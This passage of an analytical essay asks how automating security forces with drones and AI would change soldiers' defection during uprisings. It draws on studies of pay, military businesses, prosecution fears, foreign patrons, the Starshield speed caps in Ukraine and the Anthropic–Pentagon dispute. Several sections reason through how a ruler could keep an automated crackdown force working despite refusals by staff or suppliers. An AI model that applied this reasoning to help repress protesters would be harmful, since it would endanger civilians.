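Studies of uprisings are no clearer. Tófalvi compared each army's budget in the year before an uprising with its average over the preceding five years. The budgets of armies that stayed loyal had grown by 28 percent on average, and those of disloyal armies by 2 percent. But the budget of one loyal army, Georgia's in 2007, had grown by 317 percent, and without it the loyal average falls to about 16 percent. Budget growth had no significant effect once she controlled for other factors. Dworschak found less side-switching where military spending was higher, though he included spending only as a control variable.

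None of these studies measures a private's take-home pay. A defence budget also covers aircraft and generals' houses, and it excludes any income the army earns from its own companies. In Burkina Faso in 2011, soldiers rebelled over money and living conditions even though the defence budget was 28 percent above its recent average. The evidence that pay predicts defection is therefore weak, but better data might still reveal an effect.

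Soldiers may care more about how their treatment by the ruler compares with that of other forces. In Tófalvi's data, 9 of the 12 armies with a rival force that the ruler favoured were disloyal, compared with 14 of the other 36. Envy of the rival's pay could explain this, but so could lost prestige or poor coordination between the forces.

Partial automation would make it much cheaper to pay enforcers generously. Suppose a ruler spends $30 million a year on 10,000 soldiers, or $3,000 each. If 200 remote operators could do the same work, he could pay each $150,000 from the same budget. They might still refuse orders, but seldom because they were poor. Any infantry he kept on low wages could still mutiny, but he would have little reason to meet their demands if the machines kept working.

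Under full automation, soldiers' pay would no longer affect whether a crackdown went ahead, but the government's finances still could. Eva Bellin, whose work Tófalvi draws on, argues that security forces become disloyal when a fiscal crisis leaves the state unable to maintain them. Machines need electricity, spare parts and repairs, but not monthly wages, so a bankrupt ruler could probably keep using them for some time after an unpaid army would have gone home.

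### Egypt's generals and their companies

By 2011, the Egyptian army owned factories, farms, petrol stations and much else. Prospect's *In Egypt the generals are back with a vengeance* gives estimates of the army's share of the economy ranging from 5 to 40 percent, and notes that its shareholdings are a state secret which people can go to prison for disclosing. According to MESA, an association of scholars of the Middle East, the army's companies paid no taxes or tariffs and used conscripts as forced labour, and parliament did not supervise their budgets. Time reported that the revenue helped to fund luxurious social clubs and comfortable retirements for officers, which encouraged their loyalty.

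If privileges bought loyalty, these officers should have defended Hosni Mubarak. Instead they removed him in February 2011 and took power themselves.

A common explanation for why the Egyptian army turned against Hosni Mubarak is that his son Gamal threatened its companies. Many expected Gamal to succeed his father, and he belonged to a circle that had been selling off state enterprises since 2004. MERIP's *Egypt's Generals and Transnational Capital* (2012) reports that many observers thought the army had pushed Hosni Mubarak out partly to protect its own operations. An American diplomatic cable from 2008 had reported that the military considered privatisation a threat to its economic position. Other reporting by the ambassador that year, quoted by Time, suggested that the regime might be using patronage to win the army's acceptance of Gamal. If so, the patronage did not win the army over.

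Major General Mohammed al-Assar, a member of the council that replaced Mubarak, later gave a similar account. Global Issues' *Privatisation Aided Egypt Revolt, Army Says* (2011) reports that he told state television the commanders' opposition to privatisation had made it easier to side with the public. He said the defence minister had repeatedly objected to it in cabinet and had often lost the argument. Al-Assar had an interest in saying this, since it suited the council to appear to be defending the nation's property rather than its own.

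The threat was also less immediate than this account suggests. According to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the government privatised dozens of state enterprises between 2004 and 2011, but none of the army's. Retired officers even received senior posts in the privatised firms. The generals can only have been reacting to what Gamal might do as president.

In *Defection-Proofed?*, Soliman (2017) offers an explanation that doesn't require a threat. He argues that military businesses tie an army to the ruler only if the army depends on the regime for that income. An army that manages its companies independently can expect to keep them under another government, so it is free to defect. He tested this by comparing Egypt with China in 1989, Indonesia in 1998, Thailand in 2006 and Iran in 2009.

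Five cases are too few to establish the rule, and dependence is hard to judge before an uprising. *The Egyptian Armed Forces and the Remaking of an Economic Empire* (Marshall, 2015) describes how the military gained unprecedented power after the removal of Mubarak and then, in 2013, of his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi. This suggests that the officers had not needed Mubarak, but an observer in 2010 could reasonably have thought that they did, because he had issued the laws that favoured the army's companies.

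Both explanations imply that an officer's wealth matters less than how much of it he would lose if the ruler fell. A general who receives $1 million a year from army companies, and expects to keep 90 percent of it under any government, expects to lose only $100,000 a year. A colonel who would lose his entire $200,000 a year has twice as much at stake. GIGA similarly concluded from case studies of Burma in 1988, Sudan in 1985 and East Germany in 1989 that armies defend a ruler when their leaders' physical and economic well-being depends on his survival.

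Chin and colleagues use the term "outside option" for what a member of the security forces can expect after the ruler falls. In Syria, many mid-ranking officers had their wealth tied up in housing and had few prospects outside the army, so they saw the protesters as a threat to themselves as well as to the regime. Elsewhere, officers have often benefited from changing sides. In seven of the fourteen countries where Croissant and colleagues say a loyalty shift opened the way to democracy, the military secured significant privileges during the transition.

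### Past abuses and the type of regime

An officer who could keep his property might still lose his freedom. If his army has tortured or killed people for the ruler, a new government may put him on trial, which gives him a reason to keep the old one in power. An army with clean hands has less to fear. The case-by-case codings of Croissant and colleagues allow a comparison:

| Army or regime | Cases | Repression | Loyalty shift | Coup |
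|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army with a record of abuses | 25 | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| Army without one | 15 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Military regime | 12 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Party regime | 14 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Personalist regime | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Monarchy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Of the armies with a record of abuses, 56 percent repressed the uprising, compared with 33 percent of the others. If past abuses had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The gap in loyalty shifts was wider, with 24 percent of the abusive armies shifting loyalty, compared with 60 percent of the others. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 24.

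Fear of prosecution could explain this pattern. An army that steps aside lets others decide whether to try its officers, whereas one that represses or seizes power keeps some control over that decision. But this is one of several comparisons that could be made from the same forty cases, so the pattern needs testing on other cases.

It may also have a simpler cause, since past abuses may show what an army is willing to do as much as what its officers fear. The coding counts an army as abusive if, among other things, it has previously repressed protests, and an army may shoot protesters twice for reasons unrelated to courts. Poland's army had no such record when it fired on workers in 1956, but it did when it fired on workers again in 1970.

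Argentina's officers had waged a covert "dirty war" against their own society, but they gave up power in 1982 after losing the Falklands War. China's army had no history of large-scale abuses before it killed demonstrators in 1989.

The type of regime is a stronger predictor of repression. Armies repressed in 9 of 12 military regimes, where they were defending a government of their own officers, but in only 10 of the other 28 cases. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 26. The effects of regime type and past abuses are hard to separate because 10 of the 12 military regimes had abusive armies. Outside military regimes, 7 of 15 abusive armies repressed, compared with 3 of 13 others. This difference is consistent with fear of prosecution making armies more likely to repress, but 28 cases are too few to establish it.

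The evidence on personalist regimes, in which one leader holds power rather than a party or the army, is more puzzling. Croissant and colleagues found that these regimes' armies repressed in only 3 of 12 cases. Yet in the 181 uprisings that Chin and colleagues studied, personalised forces repressed more than others, at least in the early stages. The studies measure different things. Croissant and colleagues assign each regime to one type and record what the regular army did. Chin and colleagues measure the ruler's personal control of the security forces year by year, and count repression by any part of the state. A presidential guard can shoot while a neglected army stays in barracks, and the army may have so little to lose because the ruler spends lavishly on the guard.

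### Who would still have to be bought

Pay, privileges and fear of prosecution do not influence a machine, but people must still own it, fund it and order its deployment, and they can gain or lose from the ruler's fall. These incentives should therefore affect their loyalty much as they affect a general's today.

This argument is right about motives, but it assumes that the officer remains pivotal, meaning that his decision changes what happens. The earlier algebra treated the ruler's chance of falling as fixed, which is reasonable for one private among thousands. A general can change it. Let q be the probability that the ruler falls if the general obeys, and p the higher probability if he refuses. Let S be what he loses whenever the ruler falls, such as his companies or his protection from trial for past crimes. As before, D is his punishment for refusing if the ruler survives. L is now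 the additional harm that he suffers for obeying this particular order if the ruler falls. Obeying costs him q(S + L) on average, and refusing costs him pS + (1 − p)D. He should obey when

qL < (p − q)S + (1 − p)D.

His stake in the regime, S, is multiplied by p − q, the amount by which his refusal raises the ruler's chance of falling. Suppose L is 4, D is 2, and the ruler's chance of falling is 80 percent if the general refuses and 30 percent if he obeys. With no stake in the regime, the general should refuse, because 1.2 is greater than 0.4. With a stake of 10, the right-hand side rises from 0.4 to 5.4, so he should obey.

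If machines can hold the capital without him, and the ruler has a 10 percent chance of falling whether or not he obeys, the term with S disappears, so how much he owns no longer affects his choice. He should still obey, because 0.4 is less than 1.8, but only for fear of punishment.

(The formula leaves out bargains in which an officer saves his property by changing sides. Egypt's generals kept theirs, so their S was small.)

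The formula also suggests why a private's loyalty is hard to buy. Whether he shoots barely affects whether the regime survives to keep providing his job, and better pay doesn't change that. Good pay can still raise D by making him afraid of dismissal.

### When commanders stop being pivotal

Senior officers would probably remain pivotal under partial automation, and some would become more so. If one commander controlled the operators who had replaced three divisions, he could do more to save or ruin the government than any of the three generals who had led those divisions, so the government would have to offer him more to keep him loyal.

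Under full automation, officers could lose this position if the ruler controlled the machines himself or kept spare commanders as well as spare operators. He would then no longer need to buy any particular officer's loyalty. Chin and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Sudduth for the claim that dictators purge military rivals when the risk of a coup is low. If so, officers who lost their power to stop a crackdown could soon lose their companies too. Their stakes in those companies might then predict which officers plot and which ones the ruler purges, but no longer whether the machines carry out his orders.

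Generals could foresee this. GIGA found that dictators fell when they could not credibly promise their commanders future spoils, or threaten them with severe enough penalties for defecting. A ruler who is buying machines to replace his generals has trouble making that promise credible, because he will have much less reason to keep it once the machines work. Egypt's army removed Hosni Mubarak before his son Gamal had taken any of its companies. Officers facing an automated force might likewise act against the ruler before they lost anything, while they still commanded enough soldiers to succeed. They could also demand control of the machines, or ownership of the companies that maintain them, in exchange for their consent.

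Officers who can't stop a crackdown may still be able to remove the ruler afterwards. Gomułka's soldiers obeyed him in 1970, but his colleagues replaced him. If an automated force was controlled by whoever held the office of president, a committee that voted the president out would also gain control of the force. Its members' personal stakes would then affect whether he stayed in power, even if they didn't affect whether his orders were carried out. He could prevent this only by keeping personal control of the machines, whatever office he held.

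Military businesses would therefore still help predict defection under partial automation, provided that researchers asked who could keep them if the ruler fell. Under full automation, they would matter only where their owners could still withhold the machines or remove the ruler. An army whose factories relied on conscript labour might also want to keep conscription for commercial reasons after machines had replaced soldiers on the streets.

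### Trials when few people give the orders

Fear of prosecution would probably grow under partial automation. When a platoon fires into a crowd, a prosecutor may never learn whose bullets killed anyone, but a drone system's records could identify the operator and the officer who approved the strike. Fewer people would share the blame, and each would be easier to convict if the records survived.

Fear of prosecution could make commanders disobedient or loyal, depending on when they felt it. Before anyone has died, the prospect of a trial raises L and gives a commander a reason to refuse. Once he has approved a killing, his guilt becomes part of S and gives him a reason to keep the ruler in power. A ruler could exploit this by having every commander authorise a lethal strike early in the crisis. He could implicate all of twenty commanders within hours, but only some of the soldiers in a mass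 army.

The opposition could respond by offering an amnesty. Pardoning twenty people is easier than pardoning an army, although the victims' families might object just as strongly. The twenty would also have to believe that the next government would honour the offer.

Under full automation, fear of prosecution would affect whoever set the rules for using force and switched the machines on. If this had to be an officer whom the ruler could not replace, his fear of a trial could still stop the operation. If the ruler did it himself, fear would do little to restrain him, because he usually has more to lose from his own fall than anyone else. Other officers would still fear prosecution for past crimes, but could no longer protect themselves by obeying orders. They might flee, destroy the records or try to seize power before a new government could arrest them.

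Automated enforcement would probably narrow the difference between types of regime. Military rulers already had their army's support in three-quarters of these crises, so machines would add relatively little. Personalist rulers had it in only a quarter, so they would gain the most from a force whose obedience didn't depend on what would happen to it after they fell, as long as they could keep control of it themselves.

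## Foreign patrons

Even a ruler who kept personal control of his machines might depend on the foreign state that supplied them. Datasets often record foreign backing as a single condition, but a patron can influence defection in several ways. It can train officers at its academies, and they may come home with its ideas about what an army is for. During a crisis, its diplomats can threaten those officers or promise them good relations with the next government. If it sends troops, or seems likely to, soldiers have more reason to think the ruler will survive. It may also supply equipment and money that the security forces can't work without. A patron can withhold spare parts regardless of what anyone in the client country thinks, whereas training, diplomacy and reassurance work only by changing people's minds.

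### Training and pressure on officers

An officer who has studied in the United States may be more willing to listen when the US government turns against his president. Kalin and Kirisci (2024), in *U.S. Military Training, External Support, and Security Defections during Nonviolent Resistance*, tested this idea on nonviolent campaigns between 1970 and 2009. They recorded how many of each country's officers the United States had trained over the previous twenty years and which Western powers supported the campaign. The two conditions seem to work in combination. Armies with American ties tended to defect when the campaign had substantial Western backing, and defection was most likely when the United States and at least one other Western power both supported the campaign.

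Of the 356 cases in the data, 31 had support from the United States together with another Western power. About 20 percent of all cases, or roughly 71, saw any defection, so at least 40 of those defections happened without joint backing. Western governments may also declare their support because an army is already wavering, and yearly data can't easily show which happened first. ICNC (2021), a study of uprisings since 2000 from the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, concludes that outside support is always secondary to what local people do and has mixed effects.

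Training can also prepare officers to take power themselves. Jesse Dillon Savage and Jonathan Caverley compared American training with coups in 189 countries between 1970 and 2009. According to The Journalist's Resource, the risk of a coup roughly doubled between low and high levels of training, while aid in weapons slightly lowered it. They argue that a ruler can divert other kinds of aid to coup-proofing, but skills and contacts stay with the officers who acquired them. War on the Rocks' *Training the Man on Horseback* gives the example of Lamin Sanneh, who took a master's degree at the US National Defense University with American aid and came home to command the bodyguard of Yahya Jammeh, dictator of the Gambia. After Jammeh purged him, Sanneh fled to the United States and helped to organise a failed coup. The link may not hold for most American training, since Kalin and Kirisci mention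 later research that found it in only one programme, which provides a small fraction of that training.

Drones are aid that a ruler can direct wherever he likes. If a foreign patron supplied drones instead of training officers, it would strengthen him without strengthening people who might oppose him. He could also do without the officers it had already trained. Suppose 100 of his 2,000 officers have studied in the patron's country. He might find it hard to run an army without them, but he could easily leave them out of the 20 posts that control an automated force.

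However, the supplier might insist on training those 20 people itself to run the equipment. Everyone whose loyalty mattered would then know engineers and officers in the supplying country. These contacts probably wouldn't make them more sympathetic to protesters, particularly if the supplier was a dictatorship.

Diplomatic pressure on a general, like his pay, can affect a crackdown only while its success depends on him. If enforcement were partly automated, a foreign patron would have fewer people to persuade and could offer each of them more, such as asylum for their families.

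### American and Soviet clients

Patrons may do more for a ruler by controlling his army than by arming it. Casey's *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020) used data on all the autocratic client regimes of the great powers between 1946 and 2010 to examine whether sponsorship helped them survive. Only Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse. Sponsorship by the United States, France or Britain had no association with survival.

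Casey traces the gap to coups. In *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024), a Democracy Paradox interview about his later book, he says that the military never ousted a Soviet-backed regime, while coups against American-backed regimes were common. Both superpowers built armies that resembled their own. American advisers wanted a professional army that kept out of politics and ran its own affairs, which in a fragile dictatorship created a rival to the ruler. Soviet advisers helped put the army under the ruling party's control.

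South Vietnam's president, Ngô Đình Diệm, understood this danger better than his American advisers did. He gave top commands to political allies and set up a paramilitary guard and several overlapping intelligence agencies, which annoyed the advisers. In November 1960, American-trained paratroopers nearly overthrew him. He telephoned the US embassy and did not get the clear support he expected, but his paramilitary guard held out until loyal troops arrived. Three years later, the United States supported the coup that removed him.

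The comparison doesn't establish that Soviet methods caused the difference, because a single party ruled most Soviet clients, often after a revolution, and such regimes may last longer regardless of who arms them. An army that never stages a coup can still fail its ruler. The East German and Czechoslovak armies stayed in their barracks in 1989, when the Soviet Union was no longer willing to send troops to rescue its clients.

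With an automated force, the risk of a coup would depend largely on who received the controls. A patron that followed the American model might give them to the general staff, giving a small group the means to remove the ruler. One that followed the Soviet model could put them in the ruler's office and keep access to the system's records, so its technicians could notice a plot and lock the plotters out. This might protect a ruler from a palace coup better than Soviet advisers did, but only as long as the patron preferred him to the plotters.

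### Guarantees and foreign troops

Foreign troops can help keep an army loyal even if they never fight. Nepstad argues that soldiers see the state as highly durable, and so are unlikely to defect, if foreign troops reinforce the regime or if other countries impose no sanctions. She applies this reasoning to Bahrain in 2011, where Saudi Arabia sent 1,000 troops, the United Arab Emirates sent 500 police, and the United States had a military base to protect.

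Bahrain is weak evidence that foreign support keeps security forces loyal. Its security forces had already cleared the protesters' camp in February, killing several people, about a month before the Saudi troops arrived. Bahrain's forces also had other reasons to obey, including their commanders' stake in the monarchy. The Saudi troops can't have created this loyalty, though they may have strengthened it.

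Foreign patrons' guarantees reassure soldiers, and most of this effect would disappear as machines replaced those soldiers. The guarantees could still sway the remaining commanders and technicians, who would have to decide whether to stay with the ruler.

Patrons might also offer guarantees more freely. A government that sends soldiers to save a foreign dictator risks their lives and its own popularity. If it lent him drones instead, its crews could fly them from home. Those crews would probably have no relatives in the crowd, and the dictator's generals could not order them to stop. But he would depend on another government for every shot, and that government could end its support much faster than it could withdraw an army.

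### The Starshield restrictions in Ukraine

A patron that wants to stop human troops from firing on a crowd usually has to persuade someone, because a battalion with rifles and ammunition can operate for weeks without foreign help. More complicated armies are more vulnerable to losing that help. The United States gave the Afghan and Iraqi armies almost all the features of a Western military, and *Why the Afghan and Iraqi Armies Collapsed* argues that this made them dependent on American support. An automated force would be even more complicated, and recent events in Ukraine illustrate what a patron can do by restricting a single component.

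Some Ukrainian drones rely on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service. In mid-October 2026, overnight and without warning, terminals began to lose their connection when they moved fast. Troops had to cancel combat missions (The Record, *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*), and one army corps told NV that it had called off some of its drone flights (*Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h*, 2026). According to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026), the cutoff speed started at 160 km/h, fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day, and rose again a day later.

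Ten days after the speed restrictions on Starlink began, Ukraine's defence ministry said they were over (Ravid, 2026, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*). Zoria (2026) reported in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* that the cap was back nearly three weeks later.

Who gave the order remains disputed. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that it came from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). President Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, because he blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the midterm elections. A senior US official said the president had never made such a request. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said any limits on Starshield were up to the US military or the president. In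 November, SpaceX denied any restrictions and blamed a technical problem, an explanation that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, did not believe (Cook, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, 2026).

The cap halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones. Zelensky said that interceptor drones lost contact with their operators above 100 mph (about 160 km/h), so they could not catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Ukraine kept fighting, and Andrii Biletskyi, a Ukrainian corps commander, said in October that the changes had affected military operations only briefly and had done more harm to civilians. The United States had also cut off intelligence to Ukraine in early 2025 to force progress in peace talks.

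A supplier can restrict some users and not others. The first speed limits on Starlink terminals, in early 2026, were a response to Russian units using the terminals to guide drones. Meduza explains that Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield's protocols. A patron might similarly disable a client's machines in the capital but not those at the border.

A dictator clearing a square would be less exposed to this restriction than Ukraine, which is defending itself in a war, because a drone hovering over a crowd never needs to fly at 160 km/h. The dictator also controls the telephone masts and cables in his capital, so he might not need satellites. The Ukrainian case is better evidence for the general point that a foreign government can probably weaken a force of machines overnight without persuading anyone in it or admitting that it has done so.

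### How long machines would work without a supplier

Some uprisings end within weeks, so a cut-off may help protesters only if it takes effect quickly. Egypt's in 2011 took 18 days to bring down Mubarak. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 drones, needs 600 to hold the capital, and loses 5 percent of the working ones each week once spare parts stop arriving. After t weeks he has

1,000 × 0.95^t

drones left, which falls below 600 after about ten weeks. After 18 days he would still have about 876. A ban on spare parts would have come far too late for the crowd in Tahrir Square, though it might matter in a movement like Algeria's Hirak, which lasted more than a year.

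Other supplies could fail much sooner. The timings below are rough guesses, since they depend on how engineers design the machines.

| What the patron supplies | When a cut-off would take effect | How the ruler could prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite links | At once | Local networks, or machines that need no link |
| AI software that runs on foreign computers | At once | Software on his own computers |
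| Software updates | Weeks or months, as faults build up | His own engineers |
| Spare parts and maintenance crews | Weeks or months | Stockpiles and local technicians |
| Chips | Months or years, while the old ones last | Stockpiles and a second supplier |

Full autonomy would remove some of this dependence. A drone that chooses its own targets can keep operating after a patron cuts the link, just as it can when an enemy jams it. It needs better software and chips, which are difficult to make domestically, but a patron can't easily take them back after delivery. A patron could still disable a machine that has a hidden lock or has to contact its manufacturer regularly to keep working, and the ruler might not discover such a lock until the patron used it.

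### Ways around a cut-off

Stockpiling works well against slow cut-offs. If the ruler in the example bought 2,000 drones instead of 1,000, he could hold the capital for about 23 weeks without spare parts. Stockpiling would not help against a lock, because the extra drones would have it too.

Domestic production helps a ruler more, but it seldom ends his dependence on foreign suppliers completely. Many countries could assemble simple drones, while very few can make advanced chips. A ruler who builds his own machines around foreign chips avoids any lock a foreign supplier could have built into the other parts, and he can repair most of the machine himself. He still needs a foreign supplier of chips to expand the fleet.

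Open-weight AI models would almost entirely remove a ruler's dependence on foreign AI companies. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. Nobody can recall a copy the ruler already has. He can train it further to do what he wants, though he would still need engineers to connect it to weapons and test it. A foreign government could therefore do less by blocking access to its AI companies than by restricting chips or complete weapons, unless only the best models were good enough to run the force.

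The most serious objection to the idea that patrons would gain power is probably that rulers could turn to rival suppliers. *Understanding And Interrupting Authoritarian Collaboration*, from IFES, an organisation that supports elections and democracy abroad, notes that Russia and China have been willing to step in when Western countries cut military aid and arms over human rights abuses. A ruler who expected Western disapproval could buy from them from the start.

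Changing suppliers in the middle of a crisis is harder. The October restrictions prompted the Ukrainian military press to discuss alternatives, including in Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Yet a month later, Ukrainian soldiers told Cook that the limits were still in place, and Zelensky was still counting on their removal. Ukraine couldn't replace a satellite service in a month even while fighting for its survival, so a dictator facing mass protests is unlikely to replace one in a week.

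He could avoid the problem by dividing his force in advance. In the example, with 600 drones from one patron and 600 from another, he could still hold the capital for a while after losing either supplier. This is counterbalancing applied to foreign states instead of generals. A divided force costs more, the two systems may not work together, and each patron may object to the other's technicians having access to its equipment.

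A ruler with time and money could escape much of his dependence on a foreign patron. Large countries with their own industries might escape nearly all of it. Small or poor countries, which buy complete systems and pay foreign technicians to maintain them, would probably depend on patrons more with machines than they did with infantry.

### Patrons that would not want to stop the machines

A patron's control over the machines does not help protesters if the patron wants the ruler to win. The reported order to limit Starshield followed a dispute about refineries and fuel prices, and had nothing to do with protecting civilians from the drones. Democracies may also hold back even when they disapprove. IFES describes a "race to the bottom" in which they go easier on strategically important autocracies because they fear losing leverage to China or Russia.

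If a patron's ability to stop the machines in time is independent of its willingness to do so, the probability that it stops them is the product of the two probabilities. A patron that could always stop the machines in time, but would want to in only one crisis out of ten, gives protesters a 10 percent chance that it will intervene successfully. The chance is the same with a patron that would want to stop half of all crackdowns but could stop only a fifth of them in time.

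The patrons with the most control over a ruler's automated forces probably tend to be the ones least likely to use it to protect protesters, because a ruler who expects his patron to object to a massacre has good reason to buy elsewhere or to refuse equipment that the patron can disable. A study that recorded only which countries depended on foreign technology could therefore easily find no link between that dependence and the ruler's fall, even if every patron that wanted to stop a crackdown succeeded.

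Patrons sometimes withdraw their support, as Diệm's did, and a public break would affect people as well as machines. Commanders and technicians who saw the supplies stop would have reason to think the regime was fragile, and Nepstad considers that belief one of the strongest influences on mutiny. A patron that wanted this effect would have to announce that it was withdrawing support. If it slowed the machines and blamed a technical fault, it might weaken the crackdown without giving the ruler's commanders and technicians a reason to abandon him.

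A patron could also use its control to choose the next ruler. In 1963, the United States needed South Vietnamese generals to remove Diệm, and those generals needed troops who would follow them. If a patron could transfer control of an automated force, it could offer that control to a few people in the palace, who would then not need troops to take power.

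## Refusal by operators, suppliers and software

A ruler who has protected his machines against foreign governments still needs people at home to run them. Most armed drones now in service carry no crew but rely on a large staff on the ground.

### How many people a drone needs

The US Air Force organised its Predator and Reaper drones into patrols, each of which watched one area around the clock. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts the staff of a single patrol at about 170 people. The unarmed Global Hawk needed about 260, including some 160 who analysed its images. These figures are some years old, but at 170 people each, ten patrols over a capital would take 1,700. That is about a sixth of the 10,000 soldiers in the earlier example, though still too many for a ruler to know personally.

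Few of these people fly the aircraft. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists one team of ten pilots and ten sensor operators, another of four pilots and four sensor operators, a video crew of 30 and a maintenance team of 55. Some of the analysts may work for private contractors. Lieutenant General James Slife, who led the Air Force's special operations, complains in AVweb's *Unmanned Aircraft Need Too Many People Says Air Force Commander* that a Reaper flown from Nevada still needs a crew near the battlefield for take-offs and landings.

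The US Air Force has also struggled to find enough operators. In 2019 it had 919 sensor operators for 1,277 posts, according to C4ISRNET's *Air Force doesn’t have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says*. This shortage weakens the earlier examples' assumption that a ruler had trained ten operators for every one he needed. However, the Air Force was flying constant missions abroad, while a ruler might need his reserve for only a few weeks.

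Newer systems may need far fewer operators. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones (Asia Society, *PLA Watch 14*, 2026). The Chinese firm CETC claims a ratio of 96 to one, and its engineers say the drones can complete a mission without a signal (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, 2026). The 600 drones that held the capital in the earlier example would need seven operators at CETC's ratio, or three if each controlled 200.

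DroneXL (2026) cautions that such an operator supervises the swarm rather than piloting each drone. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes current technology as one operator with several platforms, and notes that swarms have not fought on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. But supervision may be all a ruler wants. Nobody can decide each shot for 200 drones at once, so the few operators in such a force would have few individual shots to refuse.

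Technicians would still have to charge, load and repair the drones. If one technician could keep 20 drones flying, 600 drones would need 30 technicians on duty, at least four times the number of operators. Technicians could then be the largest group whose cooperation the ruler still needed.

### Which refusals would stop an operation

Some of these people could stop a crackdown within minutes, and others could only make the next one harder. The entries below are inferences from what each group does.

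| Who refuses | What would happen | How the ruler could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Commander who must approve force | The operation does not start | Replace him or give the order personally |
| Operators | Their machines stand idle | Use spare operators or more autonomy |
| Launch crews | Large drones stay down after landing | Buy small drones that need no runway |
| Repair technicians | The fleet shrinks over weeks | Stockpile drones and parts |
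| Analysts | Operators lose track of their targets | Use software, or attack less selectively |
| System administrators | The whole force might stop at once | Divide access among several people |

A Reaper drone can stay in the air for about 32 hours, so a walkout by launch crews would ground the whole fleet within a day and a half. A strike by repair technicians or a ban on spare parts would take weeks to have much effect.

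Analysts who watch drone footage could still shirk, a form of defection that automation otherwise makes harder. An analyst who recognises a protest leader on the screen can choose not to report it, and his supervisor may attribute the miss to poor footage. This could harm other protesters, though, if the ruler responded by attacking whole groups instead of individuals. Facial recognition would remove much of the analyst's opportunity to shirk.

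Whether each specialist has a substitute matters more than how many specialists there are. Suppose an operation needs five specialists, each with a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five cooperate is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If the ruler trains a substitute for each, five more people in all, a post stays empty only when both people refuse, and the chance of filling all five posts rises to 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent.

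That protection depends on the refusals being independent. If the two candidates for a post are friends, or have seen the same pictures of dead students, the second may refuse for the same reason as the first.

### Old motives in a smaller group

Ties, conscience, pay and expectations about others could all affect these remaining staff, though not in quite the way they affect infantry.

Technicians may be socially closer to some crowds than soldiers are, and a ruler would want to screen them for such ties. But specialists are harder to screen than infantry. A small minority could supply 2,000 loyal recruits in the earlier example because almost any healthy young man would do. If the country has 400 engineers who can maintain the control software, and a ruling minority of 5 percent supplies its proportionate share, only 20 of them are from the minority. They could fill 20 posts, but the ruler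 would have no spares. He would have to trust engineers from outside the minority, hire foreigners or spend years training more of his own group.

Engineers could refuse on grounds of conscience long before a crisis, when they choose what to build. Some already care how governments use their work. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). Signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than losing a job or going to prison. An engineer may also object too late, if he learns only during the crisis how the ruler is using his software.

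Pay would probably matter more as a reason to quit than as a reason to mutiny. The Washington Times (2020) reported that government auditors had found overworked US drone operators moving to the Air National Guard or to better-paid private work. A skilled engineer has what Chin and colleagues call an outside option, because he can sell the same skills under the next government or abroad. His stake in the regime, S in the formula for a pivotal officer, is therefore small even if his salary is high. To raise that stake, a ruler would do better to give him things he would lose if the ruler fell, such as a house on a guarded estate or a share in a protected company.

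Coordinating a refusal should be easier in one respect, since twenty people in a control room can find out whether the others would refuse more easily than twenty garrisons can. A ruler could respond by splitting them between buildings, changing their shifts, recording their conversations, and dividing the work so that nobody knew what the whole system was for. But people who maintain complicated equipment have to talk to each other to find faults, so isolating them could make the machines less reliable. Isolation would probably work better on operators, who need to know little about each other's work, than on engineers.

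### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can refuse too. The best-documented recent case is the dispute between Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. The dispute did not arise from an uprising, but it concerned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, two uses of AI that resemble the work of an automated security force.

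American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on those two uses. On 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without restrictions.

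Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let it exclude suppliers whose products might be open to sabotage or other manipulation.

Anthropic objected partly on technical grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law offered too little protection. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

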